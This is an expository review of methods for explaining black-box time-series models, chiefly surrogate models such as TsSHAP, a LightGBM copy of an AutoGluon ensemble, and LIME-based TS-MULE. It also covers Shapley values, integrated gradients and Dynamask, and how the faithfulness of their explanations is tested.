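# Surrogate explanations of black-box time-series models, and explanations built into the model

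## Black-box time-series models and two ways to explain them

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as a patient's heart signal or a shop's daily sales. Machine-learning models sort these sequences into categories or predict how they will continue. The best models are mostly deep neural networks, and people who rely on their predictions usually cannot tell how the network produced them. Researchers have tried to explain these models in two ways. One is to explain a trained model without changing it, for instance by training a surrogate, a second model that is easier to understand, to imitate it. The other is to design the model so that the part that computes the prediction also supplies the explanation.

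### Classifying a series and forecasting one

A time series is univariate if it has one measurement at each moment and multivariate if it has several, such as heart rate and blood pressure. In classification, a model takes a whole series and returns a label, and heartbeat recordings are a standard case. The MIT-BIH arrhythmia database holds heart signals from 47 people at 360 readings per second. *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, the 2023 paper by Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues that introduced the surrogate method TimeX, used 92,511 one-second slices of these signals. The classifier had to distinguish normal beats from two faults in the heart's electrical conduction, left and right bundle branch block.

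A forecaster instead predicts the next values in the series. For example, a shop might use the past 60 days of sales to predict the next 7. The 60 days are the look-back window, the past values inside it are called lagged values or lags, and the 7 days are the forecasting horizon. Predicting only the next day is one-step forecasting, while predicting several days is multi-step forecasting. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021) built a forecaster of closed deals for Futurice, a consultancy in Helsinki. The company had been judging its sales work by hunch and wanted to know which activities led to deals, so a forecast without an explanation would have been of little use.

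De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, write both classification and forecasting as $P(Y \mid x_{\leq t})$, the probability of an output $Y$ given the series up to time $t$. For a classifier, $Y$ is one of $K$ labels, and for a forecaster, it is a window of $L$ future values. A heartbeat classifier therefore gives one answer to explain, whereas a seven-day sales forecast gives seven, and these may need different explanations. Last Saturday's sales, for example, may strongly affect the forecast for next Saturday but hardly affect the one for Tuesday.

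### Why the models and the data are hard to read

De Felice and colleagues distinguish structural opacity from semantic opacity. A model is structurally opaque when it is unclear what role a given internal state, weight or filter has in producing the output. It is semantically opaque when its internal quantities match nothing that an expert in the field would name. Their example is an engineer whose model predicts equipment failure from temperature readings. The engineer thinks in terms of overheating, accumulated thermal stress and wear, but the network's hidden states are lists of numbers that correspond to none of these. A model with a simple structure can still be semantically opaque, as when a linear rule that is easy to write down uses variables that nobody can interpret.

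García-García and Hidalgo (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, note that machine-learning forecasters can beat classical econometric models but remain hard to audit and to use for policy. They add that seasonality and autocorrelation (the tendency of each value to resemble the ones before it) can make standard explanation techniques unreliable. If today's sales are close to yesterday's and last week's, an explanation method could attribute the forecast to any of these nearly interchangeable values.

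Time-series data also make explanations harder to check. Anyone can judge whether highlighting a dog's ears in a photograph makes sense, but most people cannot judge a highlighted stretch of a sensor signal. Queen and colleagues point out that the change from one reading to the next is often negligible, so patterns appear only over longer segments, while in text the step from word to word already carries information. De Felice and colleagues observe that clinicians may struggle to reason about "timestep 47" but can relate to the onset of tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat.

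Explanations of time-series models also need to account for context. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a hypothetical trading model that recommends selling just after a price peak. Recognising a peak takes three consecutive prices, so a method that treats every price as a separate feature misses the reason for the recommendation. A time series can have thousands of features. One activity-recognition dataset that Queen and colleagues use has 17 sensor channels and 600 readings per sample, or 10,200 inputs for each label.

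### Post-hoc and built-in explanations

The original model is the trained model whose predictions need explaining. A post-hoc explanation comes after training and leaves the original model unchanged. *CoLaX* (2026), a method for time-series classifiers, uses the term in the same way. A built-in explanation is part of the model's computation and is also called intrinsic, in-hoc or interpretable by construction.

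Post-hoc methods are attractive because they don't reduce the original model's accuracy, whereas Queen and colleagues say that in-hoc models often struggle to match the best predictors. De Felice and colleagues think this trade-off is overstated, although their evidence comes largely from outside time series. *AnchorMoE* (2026), which proposes a classifier with built-in explanations, objects that post-hoc methods separate the explanation from the computation behind the prediction, so the explanation has to be checked against that computation with tests that are themselves unreliable. Queen and colleagues also write that nobody had developed in-hoc explainers for time series. That claim is too strong, because the in-hoc work they cite one sentence earlier includes N-BEATS and the Temporal Fusion Transformer, two forecasters designed to be interpretable.

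A surrogate is a post-hoc explanation in the form of a second model, trained to reproduce the original model's outputs on many inputs. As Saluja and colleagues explain, this requires only the data and the original model's predictions, with no knowledge of its internals. A global surrogate imitates the original model across all its inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one input. Many surrogates are small formulas or decision trees, but TimeX's is a neural network, readable only in that it marks the inputs it uses.

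Such marks are usually an attribution map, which gives each time step and variable a score for how much it mattered to a prediction. For a one-second heartbeat slice, the map has 360 scores. A mask is coarser. It is a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some inputs and removes the rest. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, write the explanation of a series $X$ as $X' = X \odot M$, which multiplies each value by the corresponding entry of the mask $M$. Some methods allow mask values between 0 and 1, which also serve as attribution scores.

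Fidelity and faithfulness are different qualities of an explanation, though many authors use the words as synonyms. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the original model. Faithfulness is whether an explanation identifies what the original model relies on. Suppose the shop runs a promotion every Saturday and on no other day. The original model predicts high sales whenever the promotion flag is on, while the surrogate has learned to predict high sales on Saturdays. Their forecasts agree on every day in the records, so fidelity is perfect, but the surrogate's explanation ("because it is Saturday") is unfaithful because the original model relies on the promotion flag. Moving the promotion to a Wednesday would reveal the error, because the two forecasts would then differ. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau,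 Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes the general point that explanations with similar fidelity scores can give inconsistent accounts of the same model.

### Probing the original model directly

Many post-hoc methods take measurements from the original model without training a surrogate. Two of these methods are regularly used as baselines for surrogates.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients. The method starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (for images, an all-black picture), moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and adds up along the way how steeply the model's output $F$ responds to each feature:

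$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then sum exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output to be explained. The slope at $x$ alone can miss this change. For example, if the output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the slope at 2 is zero even though the feature produced the entire change.

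Crabbé and van der Schaar's method, Dynamask, fits a separate mask to each series. It blurs values with low mask scores towards their neighbours in time, runs the original model on the blurred series, and adjusts the mask until the prediction barely changes even though only a small fraction of the inputs remains intact. The original model therefore receives altered series, although it was trained on unaltered ones. TimeX was meant to avoid this by giving the altered series to the surrogate, but its explanation then comes from the surrogate rather than the original model.

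A method can both probe a model and copy it, as LIME does. This widely used general method alters an input many times, records the original model's outputs and fits a small linear model to them. *AnchorMoE* classifies LIME as a perturbation method, while Saluja and colleagues classify it as a surrogate method.

### Recovering a planted signal

Nobody knows for certain which readings determined a network's output for a real heartbeat, so researchers build artificial series in which they know which time steps matter. In FreqShapes, a typical dataset from Queen and colleagues, each series has 50 time steps of background noise with spikes that point up or down and recur every 10 or every 17 steps. Direction and spacing together define four classes, and a good attribution map should highlight the positions of the spikes.

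Precision is the share of the selected time steps that belong to the planted signal, and recall is the share of the planted signal that is selected. If 20 of 100 steps carry the signal and 8 of the map's 10 highest-scoring steps are among them, selecting those 10 gives a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. Lowering the score threshold for selection raises recall and usually lowers precision. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds, and a perfect map has an AUPRC of 1. A random map's AUPRC is about the share of steps that carry the signal, 0.2 in this example, so the same AUPRC can be good on one dataset and poor on another.

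Scoring at a single threshold can make a method that marks nearly every input as important look better than it is. In one of Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments, exactly one of three variables mattered at each moment. Integrated gradients marked 87% of all inputs as important, while Dynamask marked 32%, close to the third that actually mattered. Their AUPRC scores were closer, at 0.79 for integrated gradients and 0.85 for Dynamask.

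The procedure assumes that the original model uses the planted signal. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such tests, gives the usual justification: if the signal is the only thing that separates the classes and the model is accurate, the model probably relies on it. The inference fails when the generator leaves another difference between the classes, such as in their overall signal statistics, and the network learns that shortcut. It can also fail when the signal is redundant. Two neighbouring spikes in FreqShapes already reveal both direction and spacing, so a network could ignore the others, and a map that faithfully marked just those two would score lower on recall. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that their signals contain redundant information and therefore give recall less weight.

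*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which deep networks did not necessarily use the features planted for them. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) is named after the resulting problem, that the explanation is blamed for a poor score when the fault may lie with the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore distinguish ground truth about the data, meaning the features that determine the correct label, from ground truth about the model, meaning the features that influence its prediction.

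One solution is to explain a formula instead of a trained network, so that the relevant inputs are known exactly. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this with a formula that sums the squares of a few chosen variables out of 50. Precision was nearly perfect for every method, but recall, averaged over all thresholds, was 0.58 for Dynamask and at most 0.16 for the other four methods, including integrated gradients. The gap in recall overstates how much worse integrated gradients did. It always gives zero to an input the formula ignores, so it can hardly have confused relevant inputs with irrelevant ones. Its recall was low because its scores for the relevant inputs varied in size. AUPRC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

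### Removing inputs

The occlusion test needs no planted signal, so it works on real data. Removing the inputs that a map ranks highest should change the prediction, while removing the lowest-ranked ones should not. Crabbé and van der Schaar removed the top-ranked inputs from intensive-care records, which had 31 measurements per patient over 48 hours, and used a network that predicted death. They replaced each top-ranked reading with the patient's own average for that measurement, and the predictions shifted most when Dynamask chose the readings. Queen and colleagues removed the low-ranked inputs and checked how well the model could still classify the data.

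Removing pieces of a series may produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the model was trained on. For example, the training data may contain no heartbeat with a flat line in place of its main spike. The prediction may then change because the shape is unusual, even if the removed readings carried no evidence.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked whether the planted-signal test and the occlusion test agree. They planted level shifts, pulses, sine waves and trends in noise, making eight two-class datasets in which one class had the stronger or longer signal. They then trained two kinds of network, ran three attribution methods and scored the resulting maps with both tests. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. Maps for the class with the stronger or longer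 signal scored better on the planted-signal test in seven of the eight datasets, while maps for the other class scored better on the occlusion test in six. These figures may not carry over to Dynamask or to surrogates, because the series were simple and univariate and none of the attribution methods was specific to time series, though the tests should have agreed most easily on simple series.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, find limits in both tests and propose a measure that needs neither. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2017. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method, so they used axioms to argue for integrated gradients instead.

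## Training a readable copy of a forecaster: TsSHAP and the AutoGluon surrogate

The simplest surrogates for forecasters turn forecasting into ordinary regression. A developer collects many forecasts from the original model and describes each one with features that a person can name, such as last week's sales or the day of the week. The developer then trains decision trees to reproduce the forecasts from those features, and a standard algorithm divides each prediction the trees make among the features. Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023) developed this procedure at IBM Research for forecasters of a single series, in *TsSHAP*. Zhao and Ma (2025) used a version of it at Amazon Web Services to explain an ensemble, a weighted average of many forecasters, in *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*.

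### Building the surrogate

TsSHAP starts with backtesting, which shows what the forecaster would have predicted at many points in the past. If a shop's forecaster predicts the next 7 days of sales, the developer picks a past date, gives the forecaster only the sales up to then, and records its 7 forecasts. The developer then moves the date forward and repeats the process.

TsSHAP always calls the forecaster's predict() function, which produces forecasts, and sometimes calls fit(), which trains the forecaster. Classical methods such as exponential smoothing need retraining at every date, whereas developers usually train a neural network once, on all the data. Both approaches make it less clear what the surrogate copies. Retraining produces a slightly different model at each date, so the surrogate imitates a succession of models rather than the latest one. A network trained on all the data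 has already seen the sales it is forecasting and may handle them differently from new sales.

For each date, the developer computes features from the sales up to that point. TsSHAP comes with seven families of features: recent lags, seasonal lags (such as sales on the same day last year), statistics over a rolling window, statistics over the whole history so far, the date and time, holidays, and trend. Users can also add their own features and external variables such as discounts.

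The surrogate is trained to predict the forecasts rather than the actual sales. If the forecaster predicted 120 sales for a day on which the shop made 90, the surrogate has to learn 120. A surrogate trained on the actual sales would be a second forecaster, and its explanations would reveal little about the first.

As its surrogate, TsSHAP uses XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The trees predict one day ahead, and the surrogate reaches later days by treating its own predictions as if they were sales:

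$$g(T+h \mid T) = \mathcal{G}\big(y(1),\dots,y(T),\, g(T+1 \mid T),\dots,g(T+h-1 \mid T)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the one-day-ahead tree model, $y(1),\dots,y(T)$ are the recorded sales, and $g(T+h \mid T)$ is the surrogate's prediction for $h$ days after day $T$. For day 7, the feature "yesterday's sales" is therefore the surrogate's own prediction for day 6. A high score for that feature does not show what drove the day-6 prediction.

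### Shapley values and TreeSHAP

Both systems divide predictions among features with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the prediction over all orders in which the features could be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several earlier explanation methods together under this rule and named the result SHAP. For a set $F$ of $M$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

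$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change from adding feature $i$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a surrogate has two features: whether a promotion is on and whether last week's sales were high. Given neither, it predicts 100 sales, which is the base value. It predicts 130 given only that a promotion is on, 120 given only that last week's sales were high, and 170 given both. If the promotion is added first, it raises the prediction by 30, and last week's high sales then raise it by 40. In the reverse order, the high sales raise it by 20 and the promotion by 50. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which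 is 40 for the promotion and 30 for the high sales. Together they account for the rise from 100 to 170.

Lundberg and Lee call this adding-up property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that combine it with two other properties: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

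With 30 features, the formula runs over more than a billion subsets. TreeSHAP avoids this when the model consists of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how the algorithm moves down each tree and tracks what proportion of all subsets would reach each leaf. Its running time grows with $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves in a tree and $D$ the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 8, that is about a million. TreeSHAP's results are exact only for the surrogate, because the algorithm never calls the original forecaster.

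Trees also fit curved relationships that a linear formula misses. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (*Explainable AI for Trees*, 2019) simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, a linear model assigned increasing importance to irrelevant features.

The value of $v(S)$ depends on what stands in for the unknown features. The interventional version fills them in independently of the known ones, while the observational version uses values that usually accompany the known ones. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared the two on a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The interventional version gave no credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, but the observational version did because body mass index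 correlates with features that the model uses.

This choice matters for forecasts because lags and rolling averages are strongly correlated. If the trees use only yesterday's sales, the observational version still gives some credit to the weekly average. The interventional version gives it none, but may evaluate impossible inputs, such as sales of 500 yesterday and a daily average of 50 over the week that includes yesterday. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that TreeSHAP has an interventional version and one that estimates missing values from the paths the training data take through the trees, and that the two disagree whenever features are correlated. Raykar and colleagues use the interventional definition for their scores, while Zhao and Ma do not specify a version.

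### TsSHAP's explanations and tests

TsSHAP explains forecasts at three scopes. A local explanation covers one forecast, for example why predicted sales for 1 July are far above average. A semi-local explanation covers a stretch of the forecasting horizon, such as the next four weeks, and a global one covers the whole series. All three come from the same surrogate, whereas some other methods fit a new surrogate for each forecast. TsSHAP also plots how a prediction changes with one feature. For an XGBoost model that forecast a fashion retailer's jeans sales, the plot showed that discounts raised predicted sales only above a threshold and that the effect could then level off.

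Raykar and colleagues tried TsSHAP on six forecasters and five series. Some of the forecasters follow rules simple enough to check the explanations against. For one that repeats the value from 52 weeks earlier, TsSHAP attributed most of the forecast to sales 52 weeks earlier, and for one that averages the last six values, it identified the six-week average. These cases do test faithfulness, but they are easy because each rule matched a feature already among the surrogate's inputs.

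The surrogates copied complex forecasters, which most need explaining, less accurately than simple ones. On each series, the surrogate's predictions differed on average by at most about 2% from those of the naive forecaster, which repeats the last value. For an XGBoost forecaster, the average difference was between 12% and 21%, even though the surrogate was also an XGBoost model. On US unemployment, the difference between surrogate and forecaster was six times the error of a simple baseline forecast.

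Raykar and colleagues also scored faithfulness. They kept each series' trend, shuffled blocks of the remaining fluctuations, and correlated the change in the forecast with the change in the sum of the feature scores. The best average correlations were 0.654 for local explanations and 0.244 for global ones, both for the six-value moving average. But swapping the scores of any two features leaves the sum unchanged, so the measure cannot detect credit given to the wrong feature. For local explanations, the sum is the surrogate's prediction minus the base value, so the measure tests the surrogate's fidelity on altered series.

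### Copying an AutoGluon ensemble

AutoGluon-TimeSeries is an open-source library that trains many forecasters and combines them. Shchur, Turkmen and colleagues (2023), in *AutoGluon-TimeSeries*, give the ensemble's forecast as

$$\hat{y}^{\text{ensemble}} = \sum_{m} w_m\, \hat{y}^{(m)}, \qquad w_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m w_m = 1$$

where $\hat{y}^{(m)}$ is the forecast of member $m$ and $w_m$ its weight. The members include statistical methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, neural networks such as DeepAR, and LightGBM, another tree model. In a comparison on 29 datasets, the ensemble had the lowest point-forecast error on 19.

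The ensemble is hard to explain because its members use different features and, Zhao and Ma argue, need different explanation methods. If the members shared the same features, averaging would not be a problem, because the Shapley value of a weighted average is the weighted average of the members' Shapley values. Zhao and Ma first tried permutation importance on the whole ensemble, shuffling one feature at a time and measuring how much accuracy dropped, but the results were unstable. AutoGluon includes a tool of this kind, which measures how external variables (such as price) and fixed attributes (such as the store) affect overall accuracy rather than a single forecast.

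Zhao and Ma therefore trained a LightGBM surrogate. They used data from the M5 forecasting competition, which covers 1,941 days of sales at ten Walmart stores. They grouped the products into 70 series, one for each department in each store. They trained on the first 1,913 days and forecast the remaining 28.

The series differ greatly in scale, which distorts Shapley values if one surrogate covers them all. Zhao and Ma give three illustrative items with average weekly demand of 1,179.86, 116.80 and 11.66. If the three are weighted equally, the base value is their mean, about 436. Suppose the forecast for the smallest item is 14.5, an unusually good week. Its Shapley values must then add up to 14.5 − 436, or about −422. Nearly all of that total reflects the item's low usual sales, which obscures the reasons for the good week.

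To avoid this, Zhao and Ma standardise each series separately. For series $i$, they subtract the mean of its past demand $\mu_i$ from the ensemble's forecast $\hat{y}_{AG}$ and divide by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_{AG} = \frac{\hat{y}_{AG} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The smallest item has a standard deviation of 2.84, so a forecast of 14.5 becomes 1.0 after standardising, or one standard deviation above the item's average. If the base value is near zero, the scores add up to about 1.0, and multiplying them by 2.84 converts them back to units sold. The unstandardised scores correctly explained why this item differs from a typical item, but a planner usually wants to know why this week differs from the item's typical week.

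To check fidelity, Zhao and Ma plotted the surrogate's predictions against the ensemble's for the 28 test days. Most points lie close to the line of perfect agreement. The predictions matched closely for household goods at one store in California, but noticeably less closely for hobby products at one in Texas. If the two models' predictions were close on every altered input in the Shapley formula, the error in the scores would be limited, but Zhao and Ma checked only real inputs.

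Zhao and Ma attribute the difference between such series to spectral predictability, which measures how much a series' variation is concentrated in a few regular cycles. It is high for a series with a strong weekly cycle and low for random noise. Series with higher scores had more accurate forecasts, and their surrogates matched those forecasts more closely. The closer match may be partly due to the two measures used to assess it. $R^2$ can be low for a nearly flat forecast even when the surrogate is off by only a few units, and percentage error exaggerates small misses on low-volume series.

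The 70 department series were also a favourable test. Zhao and Ma chose the department level partly because 66 of its series were more predictable than noise, compared with only 496 of the 3,049 individual product series. If the link between predictability and fidelity also holds for individual products, surrogates would be less reliable at that level, which is where a shop orders stock.

Zhao and Ma suggest using predictability as a confidence score for explanations. The gap between the surrogate's and the ensemble's predictions for a given forecast is a more direct warning, and anyone who has both predictions can compute it. Their appendix offers an optional adjustment that closes this gap by multiplying all the scores by a common factor, so that the scores and the base value add up to the ensemble's forecast. Suppose the base value is 100 and the surrogate predicts 120, with 15 from a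 promotion and 5 from its being a Saturday. If the ensemble predicts 140, the adjustment doubles both scores. If the ensemble predicts 90, the factor is −0.5, and the promotion appears to *lower* sales by 7.5. Zhao and Ma say that the adjustment has no theoretical support. It also hides the cases in which the surrogate has failed.

### The injection experiment

To test faithfulness, Zhao and Ma added a price feature with a known effect on demand. In their illustration, raising the price of a 10-dollar item by one dollar reduces demand from 102 to 92 units. They compared the surrogate's Shapley values for price with the known effects and found a correlation of 0.961.

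The meaning of this result depends on whether the ensemble learned the price effect. Zhao and Ma write that they retrained the surrogate on the modified data, but they do not mention retraining the ensemble, so the published result is evidence only about the surrogate. If they did retrain the ensemble, the experiment tested the whole chain from ensemble to surrogate to explanation. If they didn't, the ensemble could not have learned the effect, and the surrogate must have picked it up from the modified data. The correlation would then show only that TreeSHAP can recover an effect from a LightGBM model trained on data containing it, and it would be just as high if the ensemble ignored price.

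In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) designed a stricter test of attribution methods on image classifiers. They randomly reassigned the labels of bird photographs so that the birds no longer predicted the label. They then made a visible change, such as adding a watermark, to the pictures in one class and trained the classifier on the result. Any classifier with over 95% accuracy had to be using the change. But on average, SHAP, the best of the five methods tested, placed only 69% of its scores in the altered region, which covered 40% of the picture.

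A comparable test for AutoGluon would retrain the ensemble on the modified sales and show that its forecasts are clearly worse without the price. Retraining alone would not be enough, because the ensemble could give most of its weight to models that don't use price, such as exponential smoothing, which forecasts only from past values.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of effects, so it would be perfect even if every Shapley value were half the planted effect. Zhao and Ma acknowledge that the two scales in their plot differ and attribute this to how they constructed the effects. For someone ordering stock, size matters as much as direction. Iyer (2026), in *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, generated artificial store data with known promotion effects, in which merchants tended to promote in weeks of high demand. One neural forecaster identified the best weeks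 to promote almost perfectly but overestimated the sales the plan added by 33% to 40%.

Zhao and Ma caution that the experiment tests only the main effect of a single added feature, and that attributing interactions reliably remains unsolved. In the earlier two-feature example, the promotion alone adds 30 sales and the strong week alone adds 20, but together they add 70. Shapley values split the extra 20 equally between the two features, without showing that it comes from their combination. Lundberg and colleagues developed interaction values that list this extra effect separately, but neither TsSHAP nor Zhao and Ma report them.

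### Features the original model may not use

Zhao and Ma chose different features for the surrogate from those AutoGluon typically uses. They limited the number of lags to avoid diluting the scores, and added rolling statistics, percentage changes, trend and seasonal components, and the age of the series. The explanation can include only these features, whatever the ensemble's members compute.

For example, TsSHAP listed the highest sales value of the previous six weeks among the features that pushed down a forecast by Prophet, a widely used forecaster. But Prophet has no such input. It adds up a trend, seasonal curves, holiday effects and any external variables, and recent sales affect its forecasts only by changing the fitted curves. The feature's score therefore describes a pattern in Prophet's forecasts rather than a step in its calculation.

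A surrogate's explanation may be enough for a planner who only wants to know that forecasts tend to fall after a sales peak. But it can become unreliable when the surrogate's feature is no longer correlated with the original model's input, for example when a shop that always ran its promotion on Saturdays moves it to a Wednesday.

The surrogate may also lack a feature that the original uses. Iyer trained forecasters on shuffled prices, so that they could not learn the effect of price. Because promotions usually came with price cuts, the models estimated the effect of promotions at 1.95 to 2.37 times its true size. They still passed a check against actual sales. These models were forecasters, not surrogates, but a surrogate without a price feature could similarly overestimate the effect of promotions on an ensemble that relies on price, and a fidelity check could miss the error.

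### Computing Shapley values on the forecaster itself

For some recent forecasters, developers can avoid these problems by not using a surrogate. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) explains forecasts of electricity demand in south-western Germany by two large pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. Both models accept histories of any length and any set of external variables, so the researchers could withhold inputs and record the new forecast. They grouped the inputs into four periods of past demand and three external variables: temperature, sunshine and holidays. These seven groups have 128 subsets, few enough to run them all. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) extends the method to two more models, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3. The resulting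 scores describe the original model, but they are coarse, with a single score covering all demand from 25 to 168 hours before the forecast.

*TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) scores every reading of every variable separately. In one climate dataset, 24 hourly readings of 14 variables make 336 inputs, far too many to evaluate every subset, so TempShap samples random orderings of the inputs instead. It replaces the readings left out of a subset with their average in the training data, which can produce out-of-distribution inputs. By default, it explains the forecast's error rather than the forecast.

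Computing time is the main obstacle to using such a method on an AutoGluon ensemble. A single ordering of 336 inputs takes 337 runs of the model, and the ensemble would have to refit its statistical members for each altered history. AutoGluon also keeps adding new kinds of forecaster, such as the pretrained model Toto-2 in *Version 1.6.0*. A LightGBM surrogate needs the ensemble's forecasts only once, for training, and TreeSHAP can then explain each new forecast without running the ensemble again.

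## Fitting a simple model around one forecast: TS-MULE and NVExplain

The AutoGluon surrogate has to match the ensemble for every store and date, whereas a local surrogate only has to match the original model near one look-back window. A curve looks nearly straight over a short stretch, so a short linear formula may match the model near that window even if no readable formula could match the whole model. But the developer has to fit a new surrogate for each forecast.

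### The LIME procedure

Most local surrogates follow LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) demonstrated on text and images. To apply it to a forecaster, the developer divides the look-back window into segments, such as weeks, and makes many variants of the window by removing segments at random, which usually means replacing them with zeros or an average. The original model makes a forecast from each variant. The developer then fits a linear model that predicts these forecasts from which segments each variant kept, giving more weight to variants that resemble the real window.

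The linear model $g$ is the one that minimises

$$\sum_i \pi_x(z_i)\,\big(f(z_i) - g(z'_i)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the real window, $z_i$ is a variant, $z'_i$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which segments the variant kept, and $f$ is the original model. The weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the real window grows, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly. The term $\Omega$ keeps the explanation short by ruling out any formula that uses more than $K$ segments.

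Suppose a shop's forecaster uses two weeks of sales to predict tomorrow's:

| Last week | Week before | Forecast | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 120 | 1 |
| removed | kept | 90 | 0.5 |
| kept | removed | 110 | 0.5 |
| removed | removed | 110 | 0.1 |

The best-fitting formula starts at 90, adds 24 if last week is kept and adds 4 if the week before is kept. For the real window it gives 118, close to the actual forecast of 120. With both weeks removed it gives 90, far from the original model's 110, but that variant has little weight. If all four variants had equal weight, the coefficients would be 15 and −5, and the earlier week would appear to lower the forecast.

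### What the coefficients describe

The coefficients describe how the original model behaves near one window when that window is altered in a particular way. A different kernel width or replacement value can change the coefficients even if the original model stays the same.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved in *Explaining the Explainer* that, for a linear model, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's true slopes, but that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features. According to Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME*, nobody has a good method for choosing the kernel width. The standard Python package sets it to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns in a table, with no clear reason for the 0.75. In the chapter's one-feature example, the feature's effect can appear positive, negative or absent depending on the width.

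LIME can also credit features that the original model didn't use for the forecast being explained. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) studies a model that applies one linear formula when a certain variable is negative and another, with different inputs, when it is positive. A forecaster might similarly use the size of the discount only in promotion weeks. When LIME explains an ordinary week, some variants may include a promotion, and the discount then gets credit for a forecast it did not affect. Whether that is a mistake depends on how wide a neighbourhood the user wants explained.

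For time series, it is unclear what counts as a neighbourhood. García-García and Hidalgo ask whether it should contain windows from adjacent dates or windows with similar past values. They also warn that adding random noise to each reading, a common way to make variants, breaks the dependence between successive readings and can produce impossible series.

Because the number of features is limited, an explanation can miss some of the evidence when it is spread over a long stretch. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) describes an experiment on artificial series containing both short shapes and a regular wave. A single run of LIME marked only a few scattered time steps. Averaging 100 runs with different random seeds recovered the whole wave but took 100 times as much computation. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of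 a 1,000-tree model with 5,000 variants, but about 10 minutes for a large image network.

A developer can at least measure how closely the linear model matches the original model's predictions on the variants, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this figure to users. A poor match is a clear warning that the explanation may be unreliable, but a good match only shows that the linear model is close to the original on the kind of variants the developer generated.

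### Choosing the segments: TS-MULE

A time series has no ready-made units like the words in a text. Single readings are too small, because neighbouring ones are nearly interchangeable, and equal-length windows can cut a pattern in half. *TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) therefore adapts LIME to forecasting models with five other ways to divide the series into segments.

Exponential segmentation makes segments longer towards the recent end of the window, with lengths of roughly 1, 3, 7 and 20 readings. Three schemes use the matrix profile, which records how far each short stretch is from the most similar stretch elsewhere in the series. The slopes scheme places boundaries where this distance jumps, since a jump may mark the start or end of a recurring pattern. The bins-min and bins-max schemes group stretches with similar distances, and differ in how they assign a reading that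 falls into two groups. SAX segmentation divides the range of values into levels, such as low, medium and high, and starts a new segment whenever the series changes level.

To compare the schemes, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring readings with zeros, measured how much the forecast error changed, and divided this by the change from replacing randomly chosen readings. A ratio above 1 means the scheme did better than random selection. They used two datasets on Beijing's air quality and one on road traffic, with three neural networks for each.

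The choice of segments made a large difference. For one network on the second air-quality dataset, Schlegel and colleagues report a score of 0.16 with exponential segments and 10.46 with bins-min. For a recurrent network on the same data, exponential segments had the highest score of all, 11.52. Some of this spread may come from the score itself, which becomes very large when random replacements hardly affect the error.

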